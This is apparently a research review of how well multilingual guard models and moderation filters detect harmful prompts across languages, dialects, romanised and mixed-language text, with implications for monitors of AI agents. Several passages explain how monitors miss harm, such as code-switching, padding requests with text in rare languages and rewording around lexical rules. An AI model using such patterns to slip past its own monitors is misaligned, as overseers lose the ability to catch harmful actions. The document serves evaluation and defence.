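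Regular accuracy figures for each language are recent. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy in each official EU language. The requirement doesn't cover Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, even though many people in Europe post in them. The value of the figures also depends on how a platform calculates them. An error rate based on removals that users successfully appeal would count false alarms but not misses, so a detector that flagged nothing in Maltese would show no errors.

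### From hate speech to agent instructions

The instruction "Forward the payroll file to this address" contains no offensive word in any language, so a toxicity word list would miss it in English as well as in Arabic. Such lists therefore give an agent little protection even in the languages they cover best. Of the results above, those on implicit hate are the closest parallel to harmful agent instructions, because in both cases a monitor has to work out what the text means without relying on offensive words.

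The problem of using one threshold for every language carries over most directly to agent monitors, because it isn't specific to hate speech. An agent's developer can check for it using only harmless requests, by comparing the monitor's scores across languages. Checking how well the monitor separates harmful requests from harmless ones requires examples of both.

Agent monitors may also have trouble with negation and quotation, though none of these studies tested this on agents. "Do not delete the backups" shares most of its words with "Delete the backups." A security report may quote an injected command to warn about it, as counter-speech quotes hate speech. A monitor that flags the familiar phrase would block the agent from reading the report, and results from the suites suggest that this kind of error is common and varies by language.

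The language gap may be a different size for agent monitors than for hate speech detectors. Implicit hate depends on stereotypes, history and insinuation, while most instructions to agents are plain, because the user wants the agent to understand them. A guard model could interpret "send 500 euros to this account" correctly in Arabic and still fail on Arabic sarcasm. However, whether an agent's instruction is harmful often depends on facts outside the text, such as who owns the account and whether the user approved the payment. Native speakers could label the hate speech cases from the words alone, but they could not do this for many agent requests, whatever the language.

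## Guard models on prompts in many languages

Tests built from chatbot conversations evaluate guard models more fairly than hate speech suites do, and they cover more kinds of harm, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. PolyGuard (17 languages) and Qwen3Guard (119 languages) did poorly on Arabic hate speech but do much better on some of these tests.

### How developers build a multilingual guard

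Developers build guard models by further training a general multilingual language model on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Such conversations are scarce outside English and Chinese, so developers usually machine-translate existing ones into other languages, and they use other models to produce most of the labels.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained guard models on 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English collection of harmful and harmless exchanges with chatbots. The rest are real conversations in several languages. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labelled the English examples by type of harm, and a third model helped settle disagreements. The researchers then copied each English example's label to all its translations.

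Copying labels is safe only if the translations keep the meaning. To check this, Kumar and colleagues had three bilingual people judge 50 examples in each of 16 languages, both in English and in translation. The majority verdict was nearly always the same for both versions, though least often in Japanese. But the annotators often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was between 0.34 and 0.48 on the English originals and about the same on the translations. Translation changed the verdicts much less than the choice of annotator did. A guard that scores well on such data mostly gives the same verdicts as the models that labelled it, but many people might still disagree with those verdicts.

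Chatbot answers were harder to translate than requests, probably because they are longer. GPT-4o rated 87% of the French translations of 1,725 test requests as entirely correct, but only 28% of the translated answers. Most of the other translated answers had a few errors. Removing poor translations from the training data made one version of PolyGuard worse on most tests but improved another, so translation errors were probably not PolyGuard's main weakness.

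Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used 1.19 million examples in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Chinese makes up 27% of them, English 22% and Korean 10%. The researchers used a translation model to extend the data to 15 more languages. All languages outside the top 13 together make up about 5% of the examples, or roughly 60,000.

The guard has had little or no safety training in about a hundred of the 119 languages it supports. For these languages, "support" means that its base model, Qwen3, has learned from text in them, and that the developers expect the guard to apply what it learned about harm in Chinese, English and a few others. The figure of 119 counts the languages the model can read to some degree, and the guard's verdicts may not have been checked in all of them.

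Several Qwen models voted on the labels, and their votes agreed closely with a small set of human labels. The training data also includes pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a phrase like "how to make" as a sign of harm.

In a further step, Zhao and colleagues trained guards on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, which made some stricter than others. When the strict and lenient guards disagreed about an example, they labeled it "Controversial". The strict setting counts that label as unsafe and the loose setting as safe.

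### Results by language

Zhao and colleagues tested their guards and several others on RTP-LX, a set of short, often toxic prompts in 40 languages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine recall with precision, the share of a guard's flags that are correct. WildGuard is an earlier guard trained mainly on English.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | PolyGuard | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
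|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 93.9 | 50.0 |
| Russian | 91.9 | 68.0 | 85.7 | 91.3 | 63.9 | 48.9 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 53.1 | 49.2 |
| French | 90.8 | 68.9 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 49.4 |
| Chinese | 90.6 | 62.4 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 47.4 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 80.3 | 48.3 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 | 75.7 | 84.9 | 17.3 | 46.6 |
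| Italian | 88.0 | 74.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 | 74.6 | 46.2 |
| Korean | 86.2 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 86.9 | 52.9 | 46.6 |
| Indonesian | 75.3 | 54.9 | 68.2 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 50.7 |
| 30 others (average) | 83.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 78.6 | 37.5 | 46.0 |

WildGuard had one of the best scores in English and one of the worst in Arabic, so its English-only safety training transferred poorly. Multilingual safety training seems to help even in languages it doesn't cover. PolyGuard averaged 78.6 in the 30 other languages, at least 22 of which are not among the 17 it was trained on.

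Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose shows the threshold problem again, lowering its score by 12 points in Spanish, 17 in English and 45 in Arabic. The guard seems to detect many toxic Arabic prompts but give them the milder label. A developer who chose the loose setting after testing it in English would lose far more protection in Arabic than in English.

Model size also matters more outside English. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard beats the 0.6-billion one by 2 points in English but by 12 in the 30 other languages. Developers who want a small, fast monitor could conclude from English tests that the 0.6-billion model is good enough.

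Llama Guard 3 has the smallest language gap in the table, but its scores are low in every language, between 46 and 51. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, the Llama Guard family officially supports eight languages, including French, Italian and Spanish but not Arabic or Japanese. Llama Guard 3's scores in the table are almost the same for supported and unsupported languages.

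Kumar and colleagues compared PolyGuard's performance in English and other languages on four tests, and the gap varied widely. On a translated moderation set from OpenAI, its F1 was 74 in English and 70 in other languages. It fell from 91 to 83 on RTP-LX and from 94 to 86 on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests. On XSafety, another multilingual set, it fell from 72 to 35. None of the eleven systems tested scored above 45 on the non-English part of XSafety, which suggests that the data or its GPT-4o labels explain some of the fall.

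### Why the same guard gets such different scores

Summary scores can hide a large number of misses. Suppose a guard receives 500 unsafe and 500 safe prompts, and flags 250 of the unsafe ones and 10 of the safe ones. Of its 260 flags, 250 are correct, so its precision is 96%. It classifies 740 of the 1,000 prompts correctly, so its accuracy is 74%. But it misses half of the unsafe prompts, so its recall is only 50%.

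Accuracy is even more misleading when unsafe prompts are rare, as they are in most real use. If only 50 of the 1,000 prompts are unsafe and the guard's error rates stay the same, it flags 25 of them and 19 of the 950 safe ones. Its accuracy rises to 96%, but it still misses half of the unsafe prompts.

In *SingGuard* (2026), Bai, He and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group found this pattern in real guards. They compared their own guard, SingGuard, with others on two multilingual tests, RTP-LX and PolyGuardPrompts. Kumar and colleagues made PolyGuardPrompts by translating the test part of WildGuardMix into PolyGuard's languages. The table shows how well the guards judged requests. The false-positive rates are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Bai and colleagues report, and the last row is a calculation for comparison.

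| Guard | PolyGuardPrompts: recall | False-positive rate | F1 | RTP-LX: recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 75% | 3% | 0.84 | 35% | 3% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87% | 9% | 0.88 | 83% | 29% | 0.86 |
| WildGuard | 64% | 2% | 0.77 | 39% | 3% | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 2% | 0.72 | 29% | 4% | 0.45 |
| Granite Guardian | 79% | 15% | 0.80 | 93% | 61% | 0.88 |
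| SingGuard 8B | 89% | 10% | 0.88 | 86% | 19% | 0.89 |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 0.86 |

On RTP-LX, Qwen3Guard in loose mode had a precision of 98% but missed 65% of the unsafe prompts. Its false-positive rate was about the same on both tests, so its F1 fell from 0.84 on the other test to 0.52 on RTP-LX almost entirely because it missed more unsafe prompts.

The tests differ in what counts as unsafe. PolyGuardPrompts contains requests to a chatbot, labelled by whether they are harmful. RTP-LX has shorter prompts and covers more languages, and Kumar and colleagues counted its prompts as unsafe if their toxicity score was above a cut-off. An insult can be toxic without asking for anything, so a guard that lets it through may be following a different policy.

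English scores help separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues report that WildGuard scored 89 on the English originals of PolyGuardPrompts and 94 on the English part of RTP-LX. Since RTP-LX was no harder for WildGuard in English, the model's fall from 0.77 to 0.55 must come mainly from the languages. The loose Qwen3Guard scored 86 and 75 on the same two English sets, so the kind of prompt explains some of its fall and the languages explain much of the rest.

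A high F1 on RTP-LX is also weak evidence that a guard can tell unsafe prompts from safe ones. About 75% of the requests in RTP-LX are unsafe, compared with 43% in PolyGuardPrompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 0.86. IBM's Granite Guardian got the second-highest F1 in the comparison while flagging 61% of the safe prompts. If Zhao and colleagues used the same labels, their strict Qwen3Guard's average of 0.839 in the 30 less common languages is slightly below the score for flagging everything. The strict setting does separate toxic prompts from harmless ones overall, but F1 alone isn't enough to tell how well it does so in Amharic or Wolof.

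When the guards classified answers instead of requests, they scored higher on RTP-LX than on PolyGuardPrompts, the reverse of the order for requests. The loose Qwen3Guard's F1 was 0.90 on RTP-LX and 0.79 on PolyGuardPrompts, and WildGuard's was 0.86 and 0.50. The main reason is again the share of unsafe cases, which is 95% of the answers in RTP-LX and about 18% of those in PolyGuardPrompts. Granite Guardian had the highest F1 on the RTP-LX answers, 0.97, but it flagged nearly all of them, and a guard that flagged every answer would get the same score.

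Judging answers is also a different task from judging requests, because a harmful request can receive a safe refusal, and an innocent-looking answer can be harmful because of the question before it. The language gap may be smaller for answers. Zhao and colleagues found that the strict setting of Qwen3Guard scored between 76.6 and 78.4 on the answers in PolyGuardPrompts in all nine languages they list separately, and the loose setting did about as well. The gap may be smaller because a harmful answer spells out the harm, while a request may only hint at it.

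Small differences between guards' scores deserve little weight, because the same guard's score can vary much more between papers. SingGuard leads both multilingual averages in its developers' own comparison, by 0.016 on requests and 0.007 on answers. WildGuard's F1 on RTP-LX requests is 0.55 according to Bai and colleagues but averages 0.44 according to Zhao and colleagues, perhaps because the two groups combined the languages differently.

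The choice of training data can also raise a model's score on one test without raising it on others. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of PolyGuard only on translated data and another only on real conversations. On PolyGuardPrompts, which comes from the same source as the translated data, the first version averaged 85 and the second 65. On a collection of other multilingual tests, both scored 75.

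### African languages

Neither PolyGuard's training data nor its test includes an African language other than Arabic. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The test part contains about 1,000 prompts in each language.

The researchers first had the language model Grok 3 write about 500 scenarios for the country or region where each language is spoken. For each scenario, it wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts in English. One Swahili scenario concerns fake charity appeals for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One safe prompt is a question about the legal requirements for registering a charity there, and one unsafe prompt is a request for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. Because the safe and unsafe prompts share a setting,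 a guard can't tell them apart by words such as "Goma" or "refugees".

Google's translation service translated the prompts, and native speakers corrected them. The "native" prompts may therefore be closer to English than real requests written in Hausa or Zulu. Three native speakers labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe.

The annotators agreed almost perfectly, averaging 0.985 on the same scale on which PolyGuard's annotators scored below 0.5. Azime and colleagues had asked annotators to review their work in languages where agreement was low, which raised the figure. The prompts are also unusually clear-cut, because the researchers told Grok 3 to make the safe ones benign and the unsafe ones highly dangerous or illegal. With few borderline cases in the test, a competent guard should score well.

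Nearly half of the guards tested had an average F1 of 53 or lower on the African-language prompts, where guessing would give about 50. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma guard did better than the 27-billion-parameter version. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the other guards tended to flag harmless prompts. Switching guards could therefore reduce missed harm but increase false alarms.

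General language models did better than specialised guards when the researchers simply asked them for a verdict. The leading commercial models generally scored well and made few errors of either kind, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about 15 points worse in the African languages than in English. The best open model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 with extra training on African languages, scored 90.6. A 4-billion-parameter version did slightly better in the African languages than in English but was weaker overall.

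These results suggest that knowing the language matters more than specialised safety training. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the guards, because Azime and colleagues gave every model the same general instructions, while developers usually train each guard on its own fixed template. But unfamiliar instructions would also hurt a guard in English, so they probably don't fully explain why the guards did much worse in the African languages than on the English versions of the same prompts.

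All the models did poorly at identifying the type of harm from ten categories. In the African languages, the best commercial models averaged an F1 of about 54, and none of the specialised guards averaged above 33. The categories were new to the guards, so these scores are weaker evidence about the effect of language than the safe-or-unsafe verdicts are. But a monitor still needs to distinguish fraud from violence if it applies different rules to them.

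The study also showed how commercial safeguards treat the same material in different languages, by using three commercial models to judge chatbot answers and recording how often a judgement failed or was blocked. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to return a judgement for 5% of unsafe prompts in English and 36% in African languages, but it never failed on safe prompts. Claude Fable 5 failed on 3% of safe prompts in English and 11% in African languages. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed, and the researchers used it as their judge. The prompts may not be the only cause of the differences between languages, because the chatbot answers also differed.

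Azime and colleagues then trained their own guard by fine-tuning AfroXLMR, a text classifier with 270 million parameters that already covered African languages, on the training part of their data and English prompts about some 40 African countries. The guard was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times larger, but it still did better in English than in the African languages. Fine-tuning a small general model, Tiny Aya Earth, on prompts paired with suitable answers or refusals raised its average F1 on safe-or-unsafe verdicts in the African languages from 75.5 to 86.8.

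The gains are encouraging for developers who can't afford a large monitor. But Grok 3 wrote both the training and test prompts, using the same instructions. Although the test scenarios were new, a guard could still benefit from having learned how Grok 3 writes dangerous requests. This kind of advantage can be large, as PolyGuard's 20-point difference between training sources shows. A test on requests written by Hausa or Zulu speakers would show how much of the gain remains.

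Another African benchmark, *UbuntuGuard* (2026), ties its test questions to written policies. According to Azime and colleagues, it contains adversarial questions in several African languages, but benchmarks of this kind typically have only a few hundred cases per language. Testing against policies is relevant to agents because what an agent may do usually depends on its operator's rules.

### What chat tests leave out

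Nearly all of these tests contain chat prompts and answers, so they are most relevant to monitors that read the user's request. A request for a phishing email is much the same whether it goes to a chatbot or to an agent that can also send the email, so a guard that misses it in Wolof will miss it in both settings. Failures on clear-cut requests also make it doubtful that the guard could handle subtler ones in the same language.

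The evidence is much weaker for step-level guards. With its standard template, Qwen3Guard classifies the user's latest message or the assistant's latest answer. Its nine categories include illegal acts and leaks of personal data, but none covers an agent that deletes the wrong files or exceeds its permissions. Two of the 78 categories in SingGuard's benchmark are for agent safety. These guards could improve at judging chat in Swahili without improving at judging tool calls. But the language gap could be smaller for tool calls, since commands are the same in every language.

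Agents also need guards that follow local rules, and even recent guards do this unreliably. Bai and colleagues tested whether guards apply a rule supplied with the case. When a new rule prohibited something normally acceptable, SingGuard enforced it in at most 57% of cases. When the content was unsafe with or without the new rule, SingGuard judged it correctly in about 76% of cases. They don't break these results down by language, so it is unclear whether a rule written in English works as well on a request in Thai as on one in English.

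The closest evidence on monitors that read an agent's reasoning comes from a test on chat models' reasoning texts, which Zhao and colleagues had people label. The strict Qwen3Guard 8B scored an F1 of 84 on these texts, compared with 81 for PolyGuard and 59 for Llama Guard 4. Zhao and colleagues report this result among their English tests and give no equivalent for other languages.

False alarms would also disrupt an agent more than a chatbot. The strict Qwen3Guard flagged about 9% of the safe requests in PolyGuardPrompts. If it flagged harmless tool calls at the same rate, it would interrupt an agent that made 50 calls four or five times per task. At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the agent would be interrupted about once in five such tasks. Qwen3Guard's loose setting would interrupt the agent less often but miss more harm, especially in languages such as Arabic.

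## Dialects, mixed languages and romanised text

Most tests of guard models treat English or Arabic as a single language, but many people write in a dialect, mix two languages or use a different alphabet. A monitor can misread a dialect even when the language has plenty of training text, because most of that text is in the standard variety and contains few examples of the dialect's grammar and vocabulary. If the people who labelled the training data didn't speak the dialect, they may also have mistaken its ordinary features for rudeness, which would teach the model to treat those features as signs of harm.

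### African American English

The best-documented case is African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that markers of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets learned the bias. According to a summary by Sabadin and colleagues, tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive".

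Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers from all five sets predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in Standard American English. The tweets in the two varieties were different messages, so some of the gap could reflect what people wrote about.

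An experiment by Sap and colleagues avoids that problem. Annotators who were told the likely dialect of a tweet were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The text was the same, so at least part of the bias came from the annotators.

A follow-up, *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020), estimated how likely each tweet in a large labelled dataset was to be in African American English, then grouped the tweets by topic. Two topics were especially common among the abusive tweets, and one was strongly associated with the dialect. A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat the dialect itself as evidence of abuse.

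### Three filters and five English dialects

Newer detectors don't all make the same error. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It audits the filters that check prompts in text-to-image systems, which do much the same job as a monitor that reads a user's request to an agent.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless Standard American English prompts in five dialects, giving 23,080 dialect prompts. They then ran all the prompts through three filters. NSFW-T is a small classifier from 2022. LatentGuard, from 2024, flags a prompt when its internal representation is close to that of a listed harmful concept. OpenAI's Moderation API is a commercial service.

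Each cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts missed. Lower is better for both.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 / 28.4 | 3.8 / 62.7 | 0.2 / 70.0 |
| African American | 32.4 / 11.9 | 8.1 / 47.6 | 0.1 / 73.1 |
| Chicano | 43.8 / 23.9 | 2.8 / 54.8 | 0.2 / 71.8 |
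| Singaporean | 21.3 / 25.9 | 8.6 / 58.1 | 0.3 / 71.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 / 30.6 | 1.3 / 65.4 | 0.2 / 70.2 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 / 26.8 | 6.5 / 58.3 | 0.2 / 74.6 |

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in the standard variety, but it also missed less than half as many harmful ones. Its scores rose for both kinds of prompt, so a higher threshold for this dialect might remove most of the difference. In Chicano English, false alarms nearly tripled while misses fell by less than 5 points, so the filter was much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Jamaican English, it made fewer errors of both kinds than in the standard variety.

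LatentGuard flagged more harmful prompts when they were written in dialect. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but flagging a harmful prompt is correct, so speakers of those dialects were better protected. The change still suggests that the filter responds to wording as well as content.

OpenAI's service made the opposite error from the 2019 classifiers. It raised almost no false alarms in any dialect, but in four of the five it missed more harmful prompts than in Standard American English, by 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points. Its miss rate also rose from 68.1% in standard German to 75.9% in Bavarian, and from 72.3% in Modern Standard Arabic to 74.8% in Egyptian Arabic, with no significant change in false alarms. These differences are small compared with the 70% of harmful prompts it missed in Standard American English. It may have missed so many because its policy doesn't cover everything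 the researchers counted as harmful.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the filters were reacting to dialect or just to unusual text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until a text-encoding model placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. All three filters then missed slightly more harm, but NSFW-T's false alarms changed by less than half a point. Unfamiliar spelling therefore can't explain its false alarms in African American and Chicano English. It explains more of the misses by OpenAI's service, including 2.8 of the 4.6 points in Jamaican English.

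Classifiers can raise false alarms on dialect even when their training labels aren't prejudiced. When the researchers trained a classifier like NSFW-T on standard English alone, its false-positive rate on dialect prompts differed from its rate on standard English prompts by 11.5 points on average, even though no annotator had labelled any dialect. The gap almost disappeared when dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, or about 40 prompts. This result may be too optimistic, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and the classifier reached almost 100% accuracy, so it may have learned to recognise the collections.

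The dialect prompts are another weakness. Their meaning was largely preserved when a second model translated them back into standard English, but no native speakers checked them. In one example, a description of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in the African American version, which combined spellings such as "da" with camera settings such as "f/2.0". Probably few people write image prompts like that, so the error rates for real speakers could be quite different.

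### Arabic dialects

Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic mainly in formal writing and a regional variety in everyday conversation. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 8,270 harmful prompts. Human reviewers checked the Modern Standard Arabic prompts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash translated them into Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan, Saudi and Syrian Arabic. Native speakers rated a sample of the Egyptian translations 4.85 out of 5, but nobody had yet checked the other four varieties in the same way.

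The main results measure the safety of chat models rather than the reliability of monitors. Each chat model answered the prompts, and Qwen3Guard 8B, in its strict setting, judged the answers. For each of eleven types of harm, the researchers calculated the percentage of answers that the guard flagged, then averaged the eleven percentages. They define the dialect shift for model *m* and dialect *d* as

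DS(*m*, *d*) = average(*m*, *d*) − average(*m*, Modern Standard Arabic).

For example, the guard flagged an average of 26.6% of the Karnak model's answers to Lebanese prompts and 21.5% of its answers to standard ones, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. The table gives the averages for three models built for Arabic.

| Model | Standard | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian | Mean shift |
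|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 | −0.8 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 12.9 | +1.5 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 | +3.9 |

Karnak gave more unsafe answers in every dialect than in standard Arabic, and Fanar probably did too, while ALLaM's mean shift is too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model, was safer than all three, but its rate of unsafe answers also rose, from 1.3% in standard Arabic to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects.

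The averages don't show some large changes within single categories. For requests that infringe intellectual property, ALLaM's rate of unsafe answers rose from 22.9% in standard Arabic to 40.4% in Moroccan, and Qwen's rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%, depending on the dialect. For requests about weapons of mass destruction, ALLaM's rate fell from 19.5% in standard Arabic to an average of 11.4% in the dialects, while Karnak's rose from 42.9% to between 50.2% and 59.3%. A dialect can therefore make safety training less effective in one model but not in another, even for the same type of request.

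Abdelnasser and colleagues measure such differences by subtracting a model's overall dialect shift from its shift in one category. ALLaM's Moroccan result for intellectual property rose by 17.5 points while its overall shift was +0.9, so the deviation is +16.6. That category has only 166 prompts but counts for one eleventh of the average. Without it, ALLaM's overall Moroccan shift would be about −0.8.

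The study also compared the guards' verdicts with human labels on 1,440 of the answers. The strict Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the unsafe answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 23% and PolyGuard 7%. The sample favours Qwen3Guard, because the researchers chose about half the answers from those that at least one guard had flagged, and Qwen3Guard had flagged by far the most. Qwen3Guard also wrongly flagged about 18% of the safe answers, a rate calculated from its recall and accuracy.

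Even this comparison doesn't measure how well guards handle dialect, because the models answered almost entirely in Modern Standard Arabic, whatever the dialect of the prompt. Only 22 of the 1,440 answers were in a regional variety. A guard could score well here and still fail on a request written in Moroccan Arabic.

### What mixing and romanising do to a monitor

Code-switching and romanisation can make it hard for a monitor to recognise words, even before it interprets them. A lexical monitor with an English word list could match "old files" in the Spanish–English instruction "Borra los old files", but it would miss "borra" ("delete"). Romanised words also vary in spelling. People write the Hindi word for "not" as "nahin", "nahi" or "nhi", so a word list needs to include every version.

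A learned monitor passes text through a tokenizer, a program that splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Pieces that were frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer get their own entries, so a common English word is usually a single piece. A romanised Hindi word may become several short pieces that also occur in unrelated English words. The same word in Devanagari produces entirely different pieces, so the model can't connect the two spellings unless it was trained on enough text in both. Splitting words into more pieces also makes the input longer, so a monitor with an input limit would process less of a long document.

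Some romanised words also look like English ones. "Purani files delete karo" means "Delete the old files", while "Purani files delete mat karo" means "Don't delete the old files". The only difference is the negation "mat", which a model trained mostly on English may interpret as the English word for a floor covering. A monitor that recognised only "files" and "delete" would treat the two instructions alike. A step-level guard would have the same difficulty, because the deletion command would be identical in both cases and only the user's message would show whether it was allowed.

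The results for romanised Hindi fit this account. In the eleven-language test, the word list matched nothing and the guard models ranked cases little better than chance. But the test had no Devanagari version of the same cases, so it can't separate the effect of the script from a general weakness in Hindi. It also can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of a lack of training text.

### Guards on code-switched prompts

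*MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) tested six guard models on the harmful requests in MultiJail, in English, in full translation, and in versions where a GPT model had mixed languages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged across languages for the translated and mixed versions. The MrGuard model is the researchers' own.

| Guard | English | Translated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
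| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 62.8 | 81.8 |
| DuoGuard | 90.6 | 51.9 | 71.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 | 36.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 |

Every guard did worse on mixed prompts than on English ones. None did worse on mixed prompts than on full translations, and four did much better, probably because some of the mixed prompts kept English words that the guards recognised. Chat models may behave differently. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which chat models gave more harmful answers to mixed-language prompts than to prompts in one language.

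The F1 scores understate how many harmful requests the guards miss. All the requests in MultiJail are harmful, so precision is always 100%, and WildGuard's F1 score of 81.8 corresponds to a recall of only about 69%, compared with 91% in English. Without harmless requests, the test also cannot measure false alarms, and a guard that flagged all mixed-language text would get a perfect score.

In a harsher test, Yang and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with harmless text in less common languages. Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 77 to 9 and DuoGuard's from 52 to less than 1, while MrGuard's fell only from 97 to 92. They don't report results with harmless English text around the requests, so the amount of added text, and not only its language, may have caused some of the fall. Both matter for agents, which often read long documents in several languages.

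### Singlish

Mixed-language text written by a GPT model may not reproduce the patterns of people who speak that mix. Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, draws on Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) present RabakBench, a test of 1,341 Singlish texts based mainly on comments from local web forums. They translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and ran 13 guards on all four versions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for six of the guards.

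| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |

WildGuard scored 86 on standard English tests and 79 in Singlish. Its average of 47 was low mostly because of Malay and Tamil. Chua and colleagues conclude from the gap between 86 and 47 that guards have a blind spot for local language, but for this guard, which was trained on English, a local variety of English was a much smaller obstacle than another language. Qwen3Guard did worst on the Singlish originals, possibly because the translations replaced slang with plainer words.

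Even the best scores are weak evidence that the guards can read Singlish. About 77% of the texts are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would score 87, higher than any guard's average. The labels also came from a majority vote of three language models, after the researchers compared several models with human experts on just 50 examples.

The study reports no false-positive rates but gives an example of a false alarm. Singaporeans say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro) to express frustration. The human annotators understood this, but most of the guards flagged the phrase as self-harm.

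A guard built for Singapore might do better, but RabakBench doesn't test this. The researchers used five guards to find difficult examples, including LionGuard, a moderation classifier developed for Singapore, but LionGuard isn't among the 13 guards they scored. The other four, Llama Guard 3 and three commercial services, were scored. Using them to find examples probably lowered their scores, because about a fifth of the texts came from attempts to fool the five guards.

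We may also learn little from RabakBench about how monitors handle requests to agents. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for Southeast Asian languages, criticises it for containing mostly language that people use with each other, although Chua and colleagues rewrote some of the forum comments as instructions.

### Do the same speakers suffer both errors?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that false alarms and missed harm tend to affect the same communities. They acknowledge that this is largely an inference, because most evidence of false alarms comes from English dialects and most evidence of missed harm from low-resource languages. Few studies have measured both errors for the same speakers.

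Their own test measured both errors and found one clear case, PolyGuard in Arabic. The dialect audit also measured both errors but supports the claim less. None of its three filters had both significantly more false alarms and significantly more misses in any English dialect than in the standard variety. Speakers of African American English got more false alarms from NSFW-T and slightly less protection from OpenAI's service, so a speaker could encounter both errors by using two products with different filters.

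The other studies don't settle the question. The 2019 work on African American English mainly documents over-flagging. SalamahBench and the code-switching test contain only harmful requests. RabakBench combines missed harm and over-flagging in a single F1 score.

One dataset could plausibly cause both errors. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues that compared annotators' beliefs with their labels. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A monitor trained on these annotators' labels could learn to flag ordinary messages from Black users and let through abuse aimed at them.

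## Rewording within one language

A monitor's verdict can change when only the wording differs, even within one language and dialect. This problem is simplest in lexical monitors. Suppose a rule blocks any request to an agent containing "delete the backups". The rule misses "clear out the old copies", although the agent may respond by deleting the same files. It also blocks "never delete the backups", even though the user is trying to protect them. Adding "clear out" to the rule would catch the missed request, but it would also block a request to clear out an inbox.

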